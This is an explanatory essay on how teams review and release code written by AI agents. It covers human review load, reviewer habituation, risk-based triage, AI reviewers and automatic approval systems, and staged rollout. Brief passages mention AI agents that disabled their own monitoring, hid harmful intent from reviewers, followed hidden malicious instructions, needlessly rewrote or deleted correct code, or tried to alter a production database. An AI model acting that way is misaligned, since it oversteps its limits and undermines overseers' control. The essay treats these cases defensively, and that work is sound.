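At the launch, Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". Its deputy security chief, Clinton, later described a different arrangement in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, human review limited how fast the team could move. The team now reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and people check a sample of the automated approvals.

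Anthropic says its merges per day grew more than tenfold, and Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, cites the company's figure of over 30,000 a day. Reading 30,000 merges at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working eight hours without a break. This volume makes it easy to understand why Anthropic has stopped having people read every change. The decision supports the critics' arithmetic, because the company is in the situation they describe. But Anthropic made that choice openly instead of pretending to review everything, and it kept human approval for entire codebases.

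Emma Tang, who heads OpenAI's data platform team, told the technology publication Every that her team's pull requests had increased five- to tenfold in a year. Many come from colleagues outside engineering, some of whom write programs for Flink, a system that analyses continuous streams of data, but "don't even know Flink". When something breaks, the author often can't help, and Tang's team has to deal with it. Internal reliability problems have also increased. On a related team, people still look at every pull request after an automated review, but they focus mostly on changes that are large, risky or crucial to reliability.

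Smaller increases may be manageable. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the monitoring software company roughly doubled its merges on peak weekdays without lowering its standards. This is the company's own assessment, and a doubling is much smaller than the thirteenfold rise in lines in the example above.

Unlike these accounts, Manji's describes what reviewers read, in this case at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers. Manji, the technical lead, asked the other two whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered 4 out of 5. The other answered 3 and explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This second engineer has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides. The engineer also leaves the counts in infrastructure plans to agents and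 automatic checks. In the orders database case, a person needed to see such a count, "1 to destroy".

Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the edit. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the pipeline. That engineer also approved two changes on condition that a wrong figure be fixed. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

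In the two weeks when Bashi AI fully enforced its rule that someone other than the author must approve each change, 71 of 263 merges into the main branch had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji kept no record of which of these approvals were personal decisions and which the agent had decided. Reviewers did sometimes object, and the share of pull requests where they requested changes rose from 2.7% to 5.2% after enforcement began. The evidence comes from two people who report to the paper's author, and it should not be given much weight on its own. It does show that one approval can combine an agent's reading, a person's spot checks and a decision, and that outsiders cannot see how much each contributed.

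### Whether reviewers look less closely at agents' work

Studies of public repositories give conflicting answers. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. This trend would count heavily against the objection if it were only that people stop reviewing.

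But the result depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. In the same data, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as independent, but less if the developer counts as the author. The rules on separation of duties favour treating the developer as the author.

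Studies also disagree on whether agents' pull requests draw more comments than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that maintainers merged agents' work faster than people's, but that four of the five agents drew more comments than people did. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found slightly more discussion and a longer median wait for agents' pull requests.

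*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent rather than assessments of the code. Of the agents' pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by other agents and 8.1% only by people. The study notes that a maintainer may read a change without commenting, so a missing comment does not prove that nobody looked at it.

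A better approach is to follow the same reviewers over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, using 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025. The table compares the earliest and latest tenths of these reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience.

| Measure | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
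|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pull requests did not get smaller, and the reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of people's work in the same repositories fell over the same months. The median review delay also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second, which the researchers attribute mainly to longer queues. They conclude that habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does, because people who had learned to trust the agents would approve more of their changes but still inspect them just as closely.

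That inference is shaky because most review comments point out something to fix, so a reviewer who reads just as carefully but finds less wrong will also write fewer comments. The agents were updated during 2025, and the study didn't measure whether their code improved. Its figures are consistent with habituation, but also with reviewers responding sensibly to better code. They also don't contradict Agarwal and colleagues, since more of the agents' work may get some human review while regular reviewers put less effort into each review.

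### Why attention fails

Agents write fluently, which is one reason to expect reviewers' attention to slip, and a better one than these counts. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the claims in 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review, and a recurring complaint was that polished code makes reviewers less careful. Pete Hodgson, head of technology at the company Tribe AI, said in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) that language models mostly produce good work but "sometimes they just make things look legit". These are practitioners' impressions, which Agarwal and colleagues offer as claims to test.

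Voss's plausible explanation is that people tend to make mistakes where their attention lapses, and an experienced reviewer can use a vague name or a forgotten case to find those places. An agent writes with the same apparent confidence throughout. In the encryption example, the line that would have destroyed the orders database was as neat as the lines around it. With an agent's change, the reviewer also can't ask the author what they were thinking, and has to work out the intention before judging whether the code achieves it.

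Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests instead of checking independently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that people trust automation too much when their reliance on it doesn't match what it can do. A reviewer of an infrastructure change sees passing tests, a clean policy check, a plan without errors and a confident explanation. Each covers only part of the risk, but together they make further checking feel unnecessary. Manji notes that a person who validates an agent's findings checks only what the agent found, and may miss the same problems it missed.

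As agents improve, their mistakes become rarer and harder for reviewers to catch, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In an experiment modelled on baggage screening, published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the searchers missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Later work suggested that some of these misses were hasty key presses that people would have corrected if they could. But in 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar pattern among radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half of the cases were cancers, and 30% when the same cases were mixed into ordinary breast screening.

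Reading a plan is slower than scanning a picture, so the percentages may not apply to infrastructure review. As an illustration, suppose that reviewers behaved like Wolfe's searchers and that agents improved until the share of faulty changes fell from one in two to one in a hundred. The number of faults that got past review would fall from 3.5 per hundred changes to 0.3, and the organisation would be much better off. But each remaining fault would be more than four times as likely to get past review.

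Reviewing a reliable agent's changes less closely makes sense if the concern is ordinary mistakes. It makes less sense for an agent that behaves well several hundred times and then makes a single change that serves some aim of its own. Change review was appealing because it did not depend on the agent being trustworthy, and it loses that advantage if reviewers relax because the agent has been reliable.

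### Review before agents

Defenders of review can answer that people approved changes without comment long before agents wrote them. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews with no comments. (LGTM stands for "looks good to me", a common approval message.) On manual inspection, superficial review was 3.5 times as frequent among these as among reviews with comments. Authors also added more commits after approval in these cases, so the approved version was less often the final one.

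An earlier study cited in *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) also found bad reviewing practices in 67 of 100 randomly chosen reviews from OpenStack, an open-source cloud project. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* reports that 46% of pull requests merged since January 2023 had no comments from reviewers and another 19% had fewer than three words of comments. Graphite sells code-review software, and its customers may not be typical.

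The LGTM study found no significant difference in how often developers had to reopen the issues behind changes approved with and without comments. Reviewers who left no comments may have read the code and found nothing wrong. Reopened issues may also be a poor measure of damage, since a needless permission, for example, may go unnoticed for years.

Review has always had purposes besides catching faults. Agarwal and colleagues cite older studies, including a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which review also spread knowledge, introduced newcomers to the code and kept the team aware of changes. A reviewer who has no objection may still learn that the web shop now has a second database, which is useful to know when the shop breaks at night.

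The reply is partly right. Agents did not ruin a system in which people read every line, because no such system existed. And since organisations have run for years on partial review, a large share of uncommented approvals does not by itself show that review has collapsed.

Reviewers could approve human changes after only a light review because they trusted the author. Voss, though critical of empty approvals, concedes that this trust is what lets a team ship software, and that approving a colleague's small edit without close scrutiny saves scepticism for where it is needed. The colleague had thought about the edit, could explain it, and would probably help to repair it. An agent's change carries none of these assurances unless the person who requested it has studied it. Defending light review on the basis of trust in the author therefore means giving up the claim that made review attractive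 for agents, which was that it doesn't depend on such trust.

Shared understanding suffers even more. If a reviewer only glances at a change before approving it, the person who wrote it still understands it, but when an agent wrote it, there may be nobody who does. Tang's engineers already deal with programs whose authors cannot explain them. Agarwal and colleagues describe how this could become a vicious circle, in which shallow reviews leave people knowing less about the system, which makes their next reviews shallower.

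Organisations can supply some of the backing that agent-written changes lack. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that few would reject a change just because an AI had written it. Their willingness to spend effort on it depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason tied to the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who answered questions and would maintain it after the merge. A team that insists on these conditions moves work from the reviewer back to whoever requested the change. New changes also arrive more slowly, because an engineer who starts twenty agents in a morning can't study all twenty results.

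Despite this reply, reviewers working at 60 lines a minute do not examine everything, and an organisation that counts on them to do so is relying on a safeguard it doesn't have. They would use the same 600 minutes better by concentrating on the changes that could do serious harm. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 14.2% of silent agents' requests broaden permissions and 4.5% may destroy stored data. Applied to the 120 changes in the example, those rates give at most 22 such changes a day, with about 27 minutes for each. This is enough time to read the plan, check who gains access and question the person who made the request.

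The calculation leaves out other dangers, such as newly opened network ports, and no person would properly read the remaining 98 changes. It also assumes that the right 22 can be picked out reliably. Barrak and colleagues used language models to label the changes, and they treat the labels for destructive changes as tentative.

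## Dividing the review work between people and machines

Ten reviewers with 600 minutes a day between them can't properly read 120 agent-written changes. Their team can cut the number of changes, make each one easier to judge, or choose which ones people will skip. Teams increasingly give the skipped changes to AI reviewers, so the accuracy of those reviewers matters a good deal.

### Limiting the number and size of changes

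A team can cap how many pull requests its agents may have open. If each of ten engineers is allowed three open pull requests from their agents, reviewers never face more than thirty at once. An engineer who wants to open a fourth has to finish or withdraw another. This leaves the decision about what matters most to the engineer who asked for the work, who usually knows more about it than the reviewer does.

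A cap reduces output, and a crude one delays an urgent security fix as much as a tidy-up. But a team without a cap also loses output, in a less orderly way. *Code review bottlenecks* (John Wang, 2026) reports that at Assembled, which sells customer-support software, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. Most of the company's open pull requests were not getting merged.

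Caps on automatic merges can also limit damage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves and merges low-risk changes without human review. Meta's agents work from stored instructions called runbooks, and each runbook has a daily limit on automatic merges. The limit can be as high as 2,000 for runbooks with a good record. That is far more than people could read, but it still stops a faulty runbook from making 50,000 changes before anyone notices.

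Agents can get around a cap by putting more into each change, so a cap also needs a limit on the size of each change. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers caught far fewer defects once they went past 200 to 400 lines in one sitting. The median change from a silent agent is 302 lines, so a 200-line limit would force these agents to split more than half of their changes.

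Splitting work into smaller changes makes it easier for people to read, but leaves them with at least as many faults to find. Anthropic reports that its AI reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. That is under 0.75 issues per hundred lines for the large changes and over 1 for the small ones.

Splitting a change into several pull requests can also hide what it does. Suppose one pull request creates a role that can read the orders database, another lets the web server use that role, and a third opens the server to the internet. Each looks harmless, but together they may expose every order. Engineers at Assembled who broke large features into reviewable pieces regularly produced 20 pull requests for a single project. A change's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is, since the edit that would have destroyed the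 orders database was one line long.

### Approving a class of changes once

An organisation can also review what produces the changes instead of reviewing each change. The web shop's data team might write a module for databases that turns on encryption from the start, blocks public access and prevents deletion. Specialists examine the module once, at length. After that, an agent that needs a new database supplies only a name and a size, so a reviewer has two values to check.

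Meta does something similar with codemods, programs that make the same mechanical edit across many files. If the program fully determines the edit, Meta reviews the program and accepts everything it produces. If a language model writes the edits, the results vary, so Meta checks each one. Infrastructure teams could make the same distinction. They can approve all of a module's output in advance, because it follows from the inputs, but not all of an agent's label changes, because an agent asked to change a label can write anything.

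A mistake in an approved module, however, reaches everything built from it. Each new version therefore needs a full review, with plans for all the systems that use the module. Modules also tend to accumulate options. If the data team adds a setting that permits public access because one project needed it, any agent can use that setting, and the original approval no longer guarantees much.

### Sorting changes by risk

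For everything else, a team can decide how much human attention a change gets based on its likely harm. To catch the harms that are hardest to repair later, the team can ask whether the change could delete data, which may be gone for good; grant new access, which can let an intruder or an agent act outside the pipeline; weaken a safeguard, which lets later faults through; or reach all users at once, which leaves no time to stop it.

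| Question | Where the pipeline finds the answer | Example from the web shop | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it destroy data? | Deletions and replacements of stateful resources in the plan | Encrypting the orders database | The data team and a second person approve, after testing a backup |
| Does it widen access? | New permissions and network rules in the plan | Opening port 8080 to the internet | A network or security engineer approves |
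| Does it touch the safeguards? | Changed files, and any alerts, logs or permission limits in the plan | Dropping databases from the deletion rule | The safeguards' owners approve |
| Does it reach all users at once? | The release settings | Giving every web server a new disk image together | A reviewer has the author split the release, or records why that is impossible |
| None of these | | Adding a label | A machine reviews it, and people examine a random sample |

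If the answer to two of the questions is yes, the change needs both sets of approvers. A program should answer the questions from the plan and the list of changed files, because an agent's description of its change may leave out a deletion. If an answer depends on a value that the plan lists only as "known after apply", the program should count that answer as yes.

The questions will sometimes flag harmless changes, such as a new port on a test network with no customer data, and a team can exempt such networks. They miss high costs, gradual slowdowns and access that several small changes open in combination. A team that has had one of these problems can add a fifth question, but each added question gives people more to review.

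In the earlier example, at most 22 of the 120 daily changes destroyed data or broadened permissions. If the other two questions add eight more, the total is at most thirty. Reviewing thirty changes at 16 minutes each takes 480 minutes, which leaves 120 minutes to examine six of the other ninety in depth.

Besides applying fixed rules, Meta sorts changes with a trained model that scores each one's risk of causing an incident. A change from an ordinary automated source qualifies for RADAR only if it is among the safest 20%. The cutoff is the safest 50% for trusted runbooks and, by default, the safest 5% for human authors. A language model then checks whether every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence rating must be at least 8 out of 10. A runbook must also have gone 60 days without causing an incident.

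At Meta, RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Engineers reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that gap comes from sorting changes by risk before review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone reviews either. So the results show that Meta can pick out safe changes, but not that a machine reviews them as well as a person would.

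A clean record is also weak evidence about an agent that pursues its own aims, because such an agent could behave well for 60 days. It is weak evidence about a new model that takes over an old runbook, too. Fixed questions about the plan don't depend on the author's record, so a team should apply them even to its most trusted agents.

### Deep review of a random sample

Nobody reads most of the changes that the sorting rules classify as safe, so the team needs a way to learn when the rules are wrong. Reviewers can pick a few of these changes at random each day, examine them as thoroughly as they would a database replacement, and check what happened to the live system afterwards.

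This catches few faults directly. If 1% of the ninety daily low-risk changes have a serious fault, about 15 such changes go through in 17 working days. Reviewers who examine six changes a day will see about a hundred in that time and find, on average, one of the 15. They have a 37% chance of finding none. If that happens, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%, because at 3% they would find at least one 95% of the time.

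The sample therefore tests the sorting rules and does not replace the reading. When a reviewer finds a serious fault, the team should look for similar changes and ask which question would have caught them. The sample should be random, because reviewers who pick for themselves will probably choose changes they understand. Reviewing it also teaches them how ordinary parts of the system fit together, which they would otherwise stop learning.

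The main objection to having people review a sample of changes is that they spend limited time on changes that are nearly all fine while dangerous ones wait. A team under pressure will be tempted to drop the sample first, since nothing visibly breaks when it does.

### What AI reviewers find

Anthropic's figures for its own AI reviewer, Code Review, don't show how many faults the tool missed. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Engineers marked under 1% of findings as wrong, which suggests few false alarms, but they may have ignored other wrong findings without marking them.

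Anthropic also applied automated review to past changes and found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. All of these bugs had got past the checks the company had at the time, so the result measures what the tool adds to those checks. The result doesn't show what share of ordinary bugs the tool would catch on its own, or whether engineers would have acted on its warnings.

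An independent test produced a similar number. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced 174 known defects in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that had introduced them, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. The best reviewers found about 33% of the defects, including 46% to 49% of the most severe ones and about a quarter of those of medium severity. Maintainers had merged all of these pull requests, so these too were defects that people had let through.

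Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that asked its engineers whether the comments were useful might therefore overestimate how many defects the tool catches. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide which changes to merge. However, current models probably find more defects than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which produced the best results in their study.

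AI reviewers also object to correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected correct programs over nonexistent logic errors or requirements that nobody had stated. Some of those models were small and old, but newer ones make related mistakes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five correct pull requests. Sonnet 5.5 edited the code needlessly in all 25 of its runs. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and removed the feature in the other five. When the same agents worked from the results of a separate program that checked the project's rules, they left the code alone every time.

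For infrastructure, this is a reason to let AI reviewers report problems but repair them only after an outside check has confirmed the fault. Limiting the number of review rounds also helps. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight, and that the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink.

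### When reviewers miss the same faults

An extra reviewer helps only with faults that the others overlook. Suppose a person and a model each examine 100 faulty changes, and each misses 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model misses 40% of the 40 faults that the person missed, so 16 get past both. But some faults are confusing to everyone. If the model misses 70% of what the person missed, 28 get through:

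> share missed by both = share the person misses × share of those that the model also misses = 40% × 70% = 28%

The model still misses only 40 faults in total, because it overlooks just 12 of the 60 that the person caught. Tested separately, both reviewers look as good as before. A team can see how many faults both reviewers miss only by testing them on the same faulty changes.

Anthropic's analysis of past incidents and the test by Pereira and colleagues both estimate that a model misses about two thirds of the faults that people have already missed. If people miss 40% of all faults, adding the model's review would leave about 27% undetected. The two-thirds figure does not prove that people and models share blind spots, because a model that misses two thirds of all faults would produce the same result.

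Models from the same company are likely to share more errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code from its own family has the same training and gaps, so without an outside statement of what the code should do, it only checks the code against itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They did so more often if they came from the same developer or used the same underlying design, and also if both were highly accurate. Using a reviewing model from a second supplier may therefore help less as models improve.

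A model may also judge its own work too favorably. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research finding that models' preference for their own output is mostly justified, because strong models both write and judge well. The preference does harm when the model's own answer is wrong, since a reviewer is there to catch such errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second AI model improves code review. In five weeks of logs, the programmer paddo found 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model reported a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. But one large change accounted for 12 of the 29, some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and about a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 samples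 and found that they mostly detected the same bugs. Pairing Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with another model added more false alarms than useful findings, and in 19 samples no model found anything.

The evidence given to AI reviewers may matter more than who made the models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals. With independent sources of evidence, the approval rate was 22.9%. For the orders database, two models that see only the line about encryption may both approve the change. A model that also sees the plan and the requirement to keep every existing order is much more likely to notice the problem.

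### Automatic approval in practice

Assembled began by letting a machine approve changes that touched only tests, but there were too few such changes to matter. It then had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code review each pull request separately. A third agent reads both reviews and applies the company's approval policy. That agent uses the same OpenAI model as one of the reviewers, so the three judgements are not fully independent.

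The policy requires a good description and evidence of testing. It excludes changes of 1,000 lines or more, new design patterns, and anything involving logins, billing or permissions. The policy's owners at first compared their own judgement with the system's on every pull request, then moved to regular audits. They were surprised to find the first version far too strict. It rejected so much that engineers were unlikely to keep using it.

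In the three weeks after the launch to the whole team, the machine approved 43% of merges. Merges rose to 2.4 times their level before agents, while bug reports fell by 27%. The share of changes that engineers reversed stayed at 0.8%, so the number of reversals also rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. Merges of large changes, which people generally still reviewed, rose 3.5-fold. Wang suspects that reviewers concentrated better once small requests stopped interrupting them, but says that the rollout was not a controlled trial and that the period was too short to judge bugs. The effects over months are still unknown.

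Engineers also began to shape their pull requests to suit the policy. Some of the effects were welcome, such as added test evidence and smaller changes. But an author who learns that the limit is 1,000 lines can also split a risky change into pieces that each pass. The company tracks each engineer's approval rate, partly to spot people who are trying to get around the policy.

OpenAI's Auto-review checks commands before any pull request exists. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access to files and the network, and must ask before acting outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused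 seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI measured Auto-review's 99% approval rate on requests that users themselves had approved, so the rate shows how seldom the reviewer gets in the way and isn't evidence of rubber-stamping. The tests of protection used artificial dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible, and 99.3% of actions prompted by hidden malicious instructions in three categories of attack.

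Auto-review is probably an improvement on what users did without it. Some had switched the sandbox off or allowed every command that began with "python", and others approved commands they did not understand. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review can be misled and does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model can make a harmful request look harmless. Auto-review also failed to stop the agents that disabled their own monitoring in October.

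Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is a similar feature. The company's log of past incidents includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database. If only a machine reviews an agent's commands, the agent should not have production credentials, because one approved command could do what the pull request was meant to prevent.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which handles a pull request from review to approval. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its three parts. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward fixes failed checks and responds to comments, but does not approve or merge. Claude Approvals decides whether a change may go ahead under a policy that the team keeps as a file in its repository. The policy can require approval from one or more named people for sensitive code and can specify whether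 the author counts as one of them. A team that lets the author count gives up the separation of duties. The policy file should be protected along with the other safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude Ship* product page advises teams to begin in a mode where the tool posts its decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce those decisions once they match the reviewers'. This is sensible only if the reviewers are careful. If they approve 98% of changes without much reading, a tool that approved everything would match them 98% of the time. Running the tool on past changes that caused incidents would be a harder test.

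Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, report that merges more than doubled from June to September while the share of reversed changes fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would have risen by a fifth. Reversals also reflect only faults that somebody noticed, so an unnecessary permission might never be counted.

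### Whether people have kept their authority

One argument that people keep their authority under these arrangements is that a finance director who sets a spending limit still controls the budget without signing every receipt. Sorting by risk lets people decide which harms need their consent and spend their time where a refusal matters. Meta can permanently block a runbook after an incident, and OpenAI (2026) lets administrators set limits on Codex that its users cannot override. Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that asking whether a human read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

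It is also fairer to compare machine reviewers with people who skim sixty lines a minute than with people who understand everything. At Assembled, people still approved 57% of merges, and there were 2.4 times as many merges as before agents. People there were therefore approving about 1.4 times as many changes as before and, if Wang is right about the cause, giving the large ones better attention.

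People have arguably handed over authority, first because machines interpret the vaguer rules. A spending limit is a number, but a machine has to decide what "no new design patterns" means, and whoever applies a vague rule to thousands of cases decides much of its meaning. People then learn how the rule is working largely through summaries that machines prepare. Assembled plans to feed recurring failures back into its policy automatically, so machines would also help write the rules.

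People also need to understand a system to foresee what its rules should forbid. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of that code in mind. The power to withdraw permission may also be hard to use in practice. RADAR has reached more than 25,000 changes a day at Meta, where people were already falling behind. If Meta paused it, most of those changes would have to wait, and managers would face heavy pressure to switch it back on.

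People give up more authority when a machine decides which changes are risky. If a rule says that no plan may delete a database without the data team's approval, and a simple program enforces it, people have kept that decision even if they never read the harmless changes. If the rule instead lets Claude approve "routine" changes, they have delegated the decision about what is routine. They can still take it back if they regularly examine what Claude approved, understand enough to disagree with it, and could keep the system running at a slower pace without it.

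## Releasing a change in stages

Some faulty changes will reach production however a team divides its review work. Staged rollout limits the harm they can do. The team releases a change to a small part of the system first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong, so a fault that every reviewer missed might affect one customer in a hundred instead of all of them. The method works even if nobody understood the change or had reason to trust its author.

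Releasing a change in stages also addresses a common cause of outages. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites a public list of 63 major outages at the largest cloud companies since 2020 and says the vast majority began with a change.

### From a test environment to every server

Suppose the web shop has grown to a hundred servers handling a total of a million requests an hour, and an agent proposes a new disk image for all of them. The pipeline first builds a small copy of the shop from the same files, installs the new image there and places some trial orders. This test catches an image that doesn't start, but not a fault that appears only with real customers or on a full-sized system.

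Next, one of the hundred servers gets the new image and serves real customers. Engineers call this server a canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. The release then pauses for a few hours, because some faults take time to appear. A program that never frees its memory, for example, may run well all morning and crash in the afternoon.

During the pause, software compares the canary with a server that still has the old image. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, recommends watching measures such as error rate and response time. The comparison is fairest if the team restarts the unchanged server when it starts the canary, since servers are often slow just after starting. Comparing today's errors with yesterday's would be less reliable, because customers behave differently from day to day.

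If the canary does well, the release widens. A larger group can reveal problems that one server cannot cause alone, such as too many connections to the orders database. If it does badly, the software halts the release without waiting for a person:

```
for count in [1, 10, 50]:
    install the new image on that many servers
    wait 3 hours
    if error_rate(new image) - error_rate(old image) > allowed_difference:
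        put the old image back
        alert the engineer on call
        stop
install the new image on the remaining servers
```

Staged release works only for things that exist in many copies. The shop has one orders database, so the edit that would have destroyed it could not have been tried on 1% of databases first. A firewall rule shared by all hundred servers also takes effect everywhere at once. A team can sometimes create copies, by attaching a second firewall to one server or rehearsing a database change on restored data. Otherwise the team has to rely entirely on the checks made before release.

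### How long to wait

Suppose the new image has a fault that strikes one request in 10,000 at random, and the canary serves 10,000 requests an hour. If *p* is the chance that a request fails and *n* is the number of requests, then:

> chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

After one hour, the chance that all 10,000 requests succeeded is about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is 63%. After three hours and 30,000 requests, it is 95%. Rarer faults need much longer:

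| The fault strikes one request in | Chance of a failure in the first hour | Time until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 18 minutes |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3 hours |
| 100,000 | 10% | 30 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 12.5 days |

On average, the one-in-10,000 fault spoils three requests during three hours on the canary. On all hundred servers it would spoil 300.

But a failure may go unnoticed, because some requests fail on any server, as when a customer's connection drops or a payment company responds too slowly. If one request in a thousand fails this way, an unchanged server records about ten errors an hour and the canary about eleven. After three hours, the expected totals are 30 and 33, and chance alone often moves such totals by five or six. Catching this fault 95% of the time, while wrongly halting 5% of harmless releases, would require comparing the two servers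 for about 227 hours, or more than nine days.

The team can shorten the comparison by using more servers. With ten canaries and ten unchanged servers, it takes about 23 hours, but the fault affects ten times as many customers each hour. Sorting errors by type is often better. If the fault produces an error message that unchanged servers never produce, one occurrence is enough to raise the alarm, and the three-hour wait is reasonable again.

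All these figures assume that the fault occurs at random. If it occurs only under a condition that never arises on the canary, the chance of seeing it there is zero, however long the team waits.

### Switches that turn a feature off

A feature switch, or feature flag, is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while the program runs. A team can install a new checkout page on every server with its switch off, then turn it on for 1% of customers. If orders start to fail, someone can turn it off in seconds, whereas building and releasing a corrected version might take an hour.

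Some switches are only for emergencies: the feature starts out on, and engineers turn it off if it causes trouble. This shortens an outage but doesn't prevent one, because the feature may already have failed everywhere. If the feature is off at first and engineers turn it on gradually, it gets its own staged rollout.

Switches can cause failures too. Google Cloud (2025) reported 8 hours and 42 minutes of problems with rented servers that May, after a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag. In Terraform, engineers often write a switch as a variable that determines whether a resource exists. Turning the switch off destroys the resource, so using it to shut off a database in an emergency deletes the data.

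A team also has to control who can use the switches. If an agent can turn features on from a web page, it can change production without a pull request. The team could let any engineer on call turn a feature off, but require the ordinary review to turn it on. It should also remove old switches, since ten of them have 1,024 possible combinations and nobody will test them all.

### Changes that reached the whole system at once

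Four large outages show how staging fails in practice, at companies with long experience of using it. Nobody has attributed any of them to AI-written changes. Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its November 2026 outage, and Hall points out that AWS blamed its October 2025 outage on a defect in its automation. Woodruff, who believes that AI is producing code faster than people can vet it, concedes that he cannot point to one outage caused by AI-written code.

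Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with a change that the company had released in stages. On 29 May, engineers added a new check to Service Control, a program that decides whether requests to Google's cloud are within the customer's limits. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the new code went out region by region. Nothing failed during the rollout, because the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change and nobody made one in that time.

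Two weeks later, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes explains that this database is built to copy data between data centres worldwide in real time. Within seconds the blank fields had reached every region. The new code could not handle them, so Service Control crashed repeatedly.

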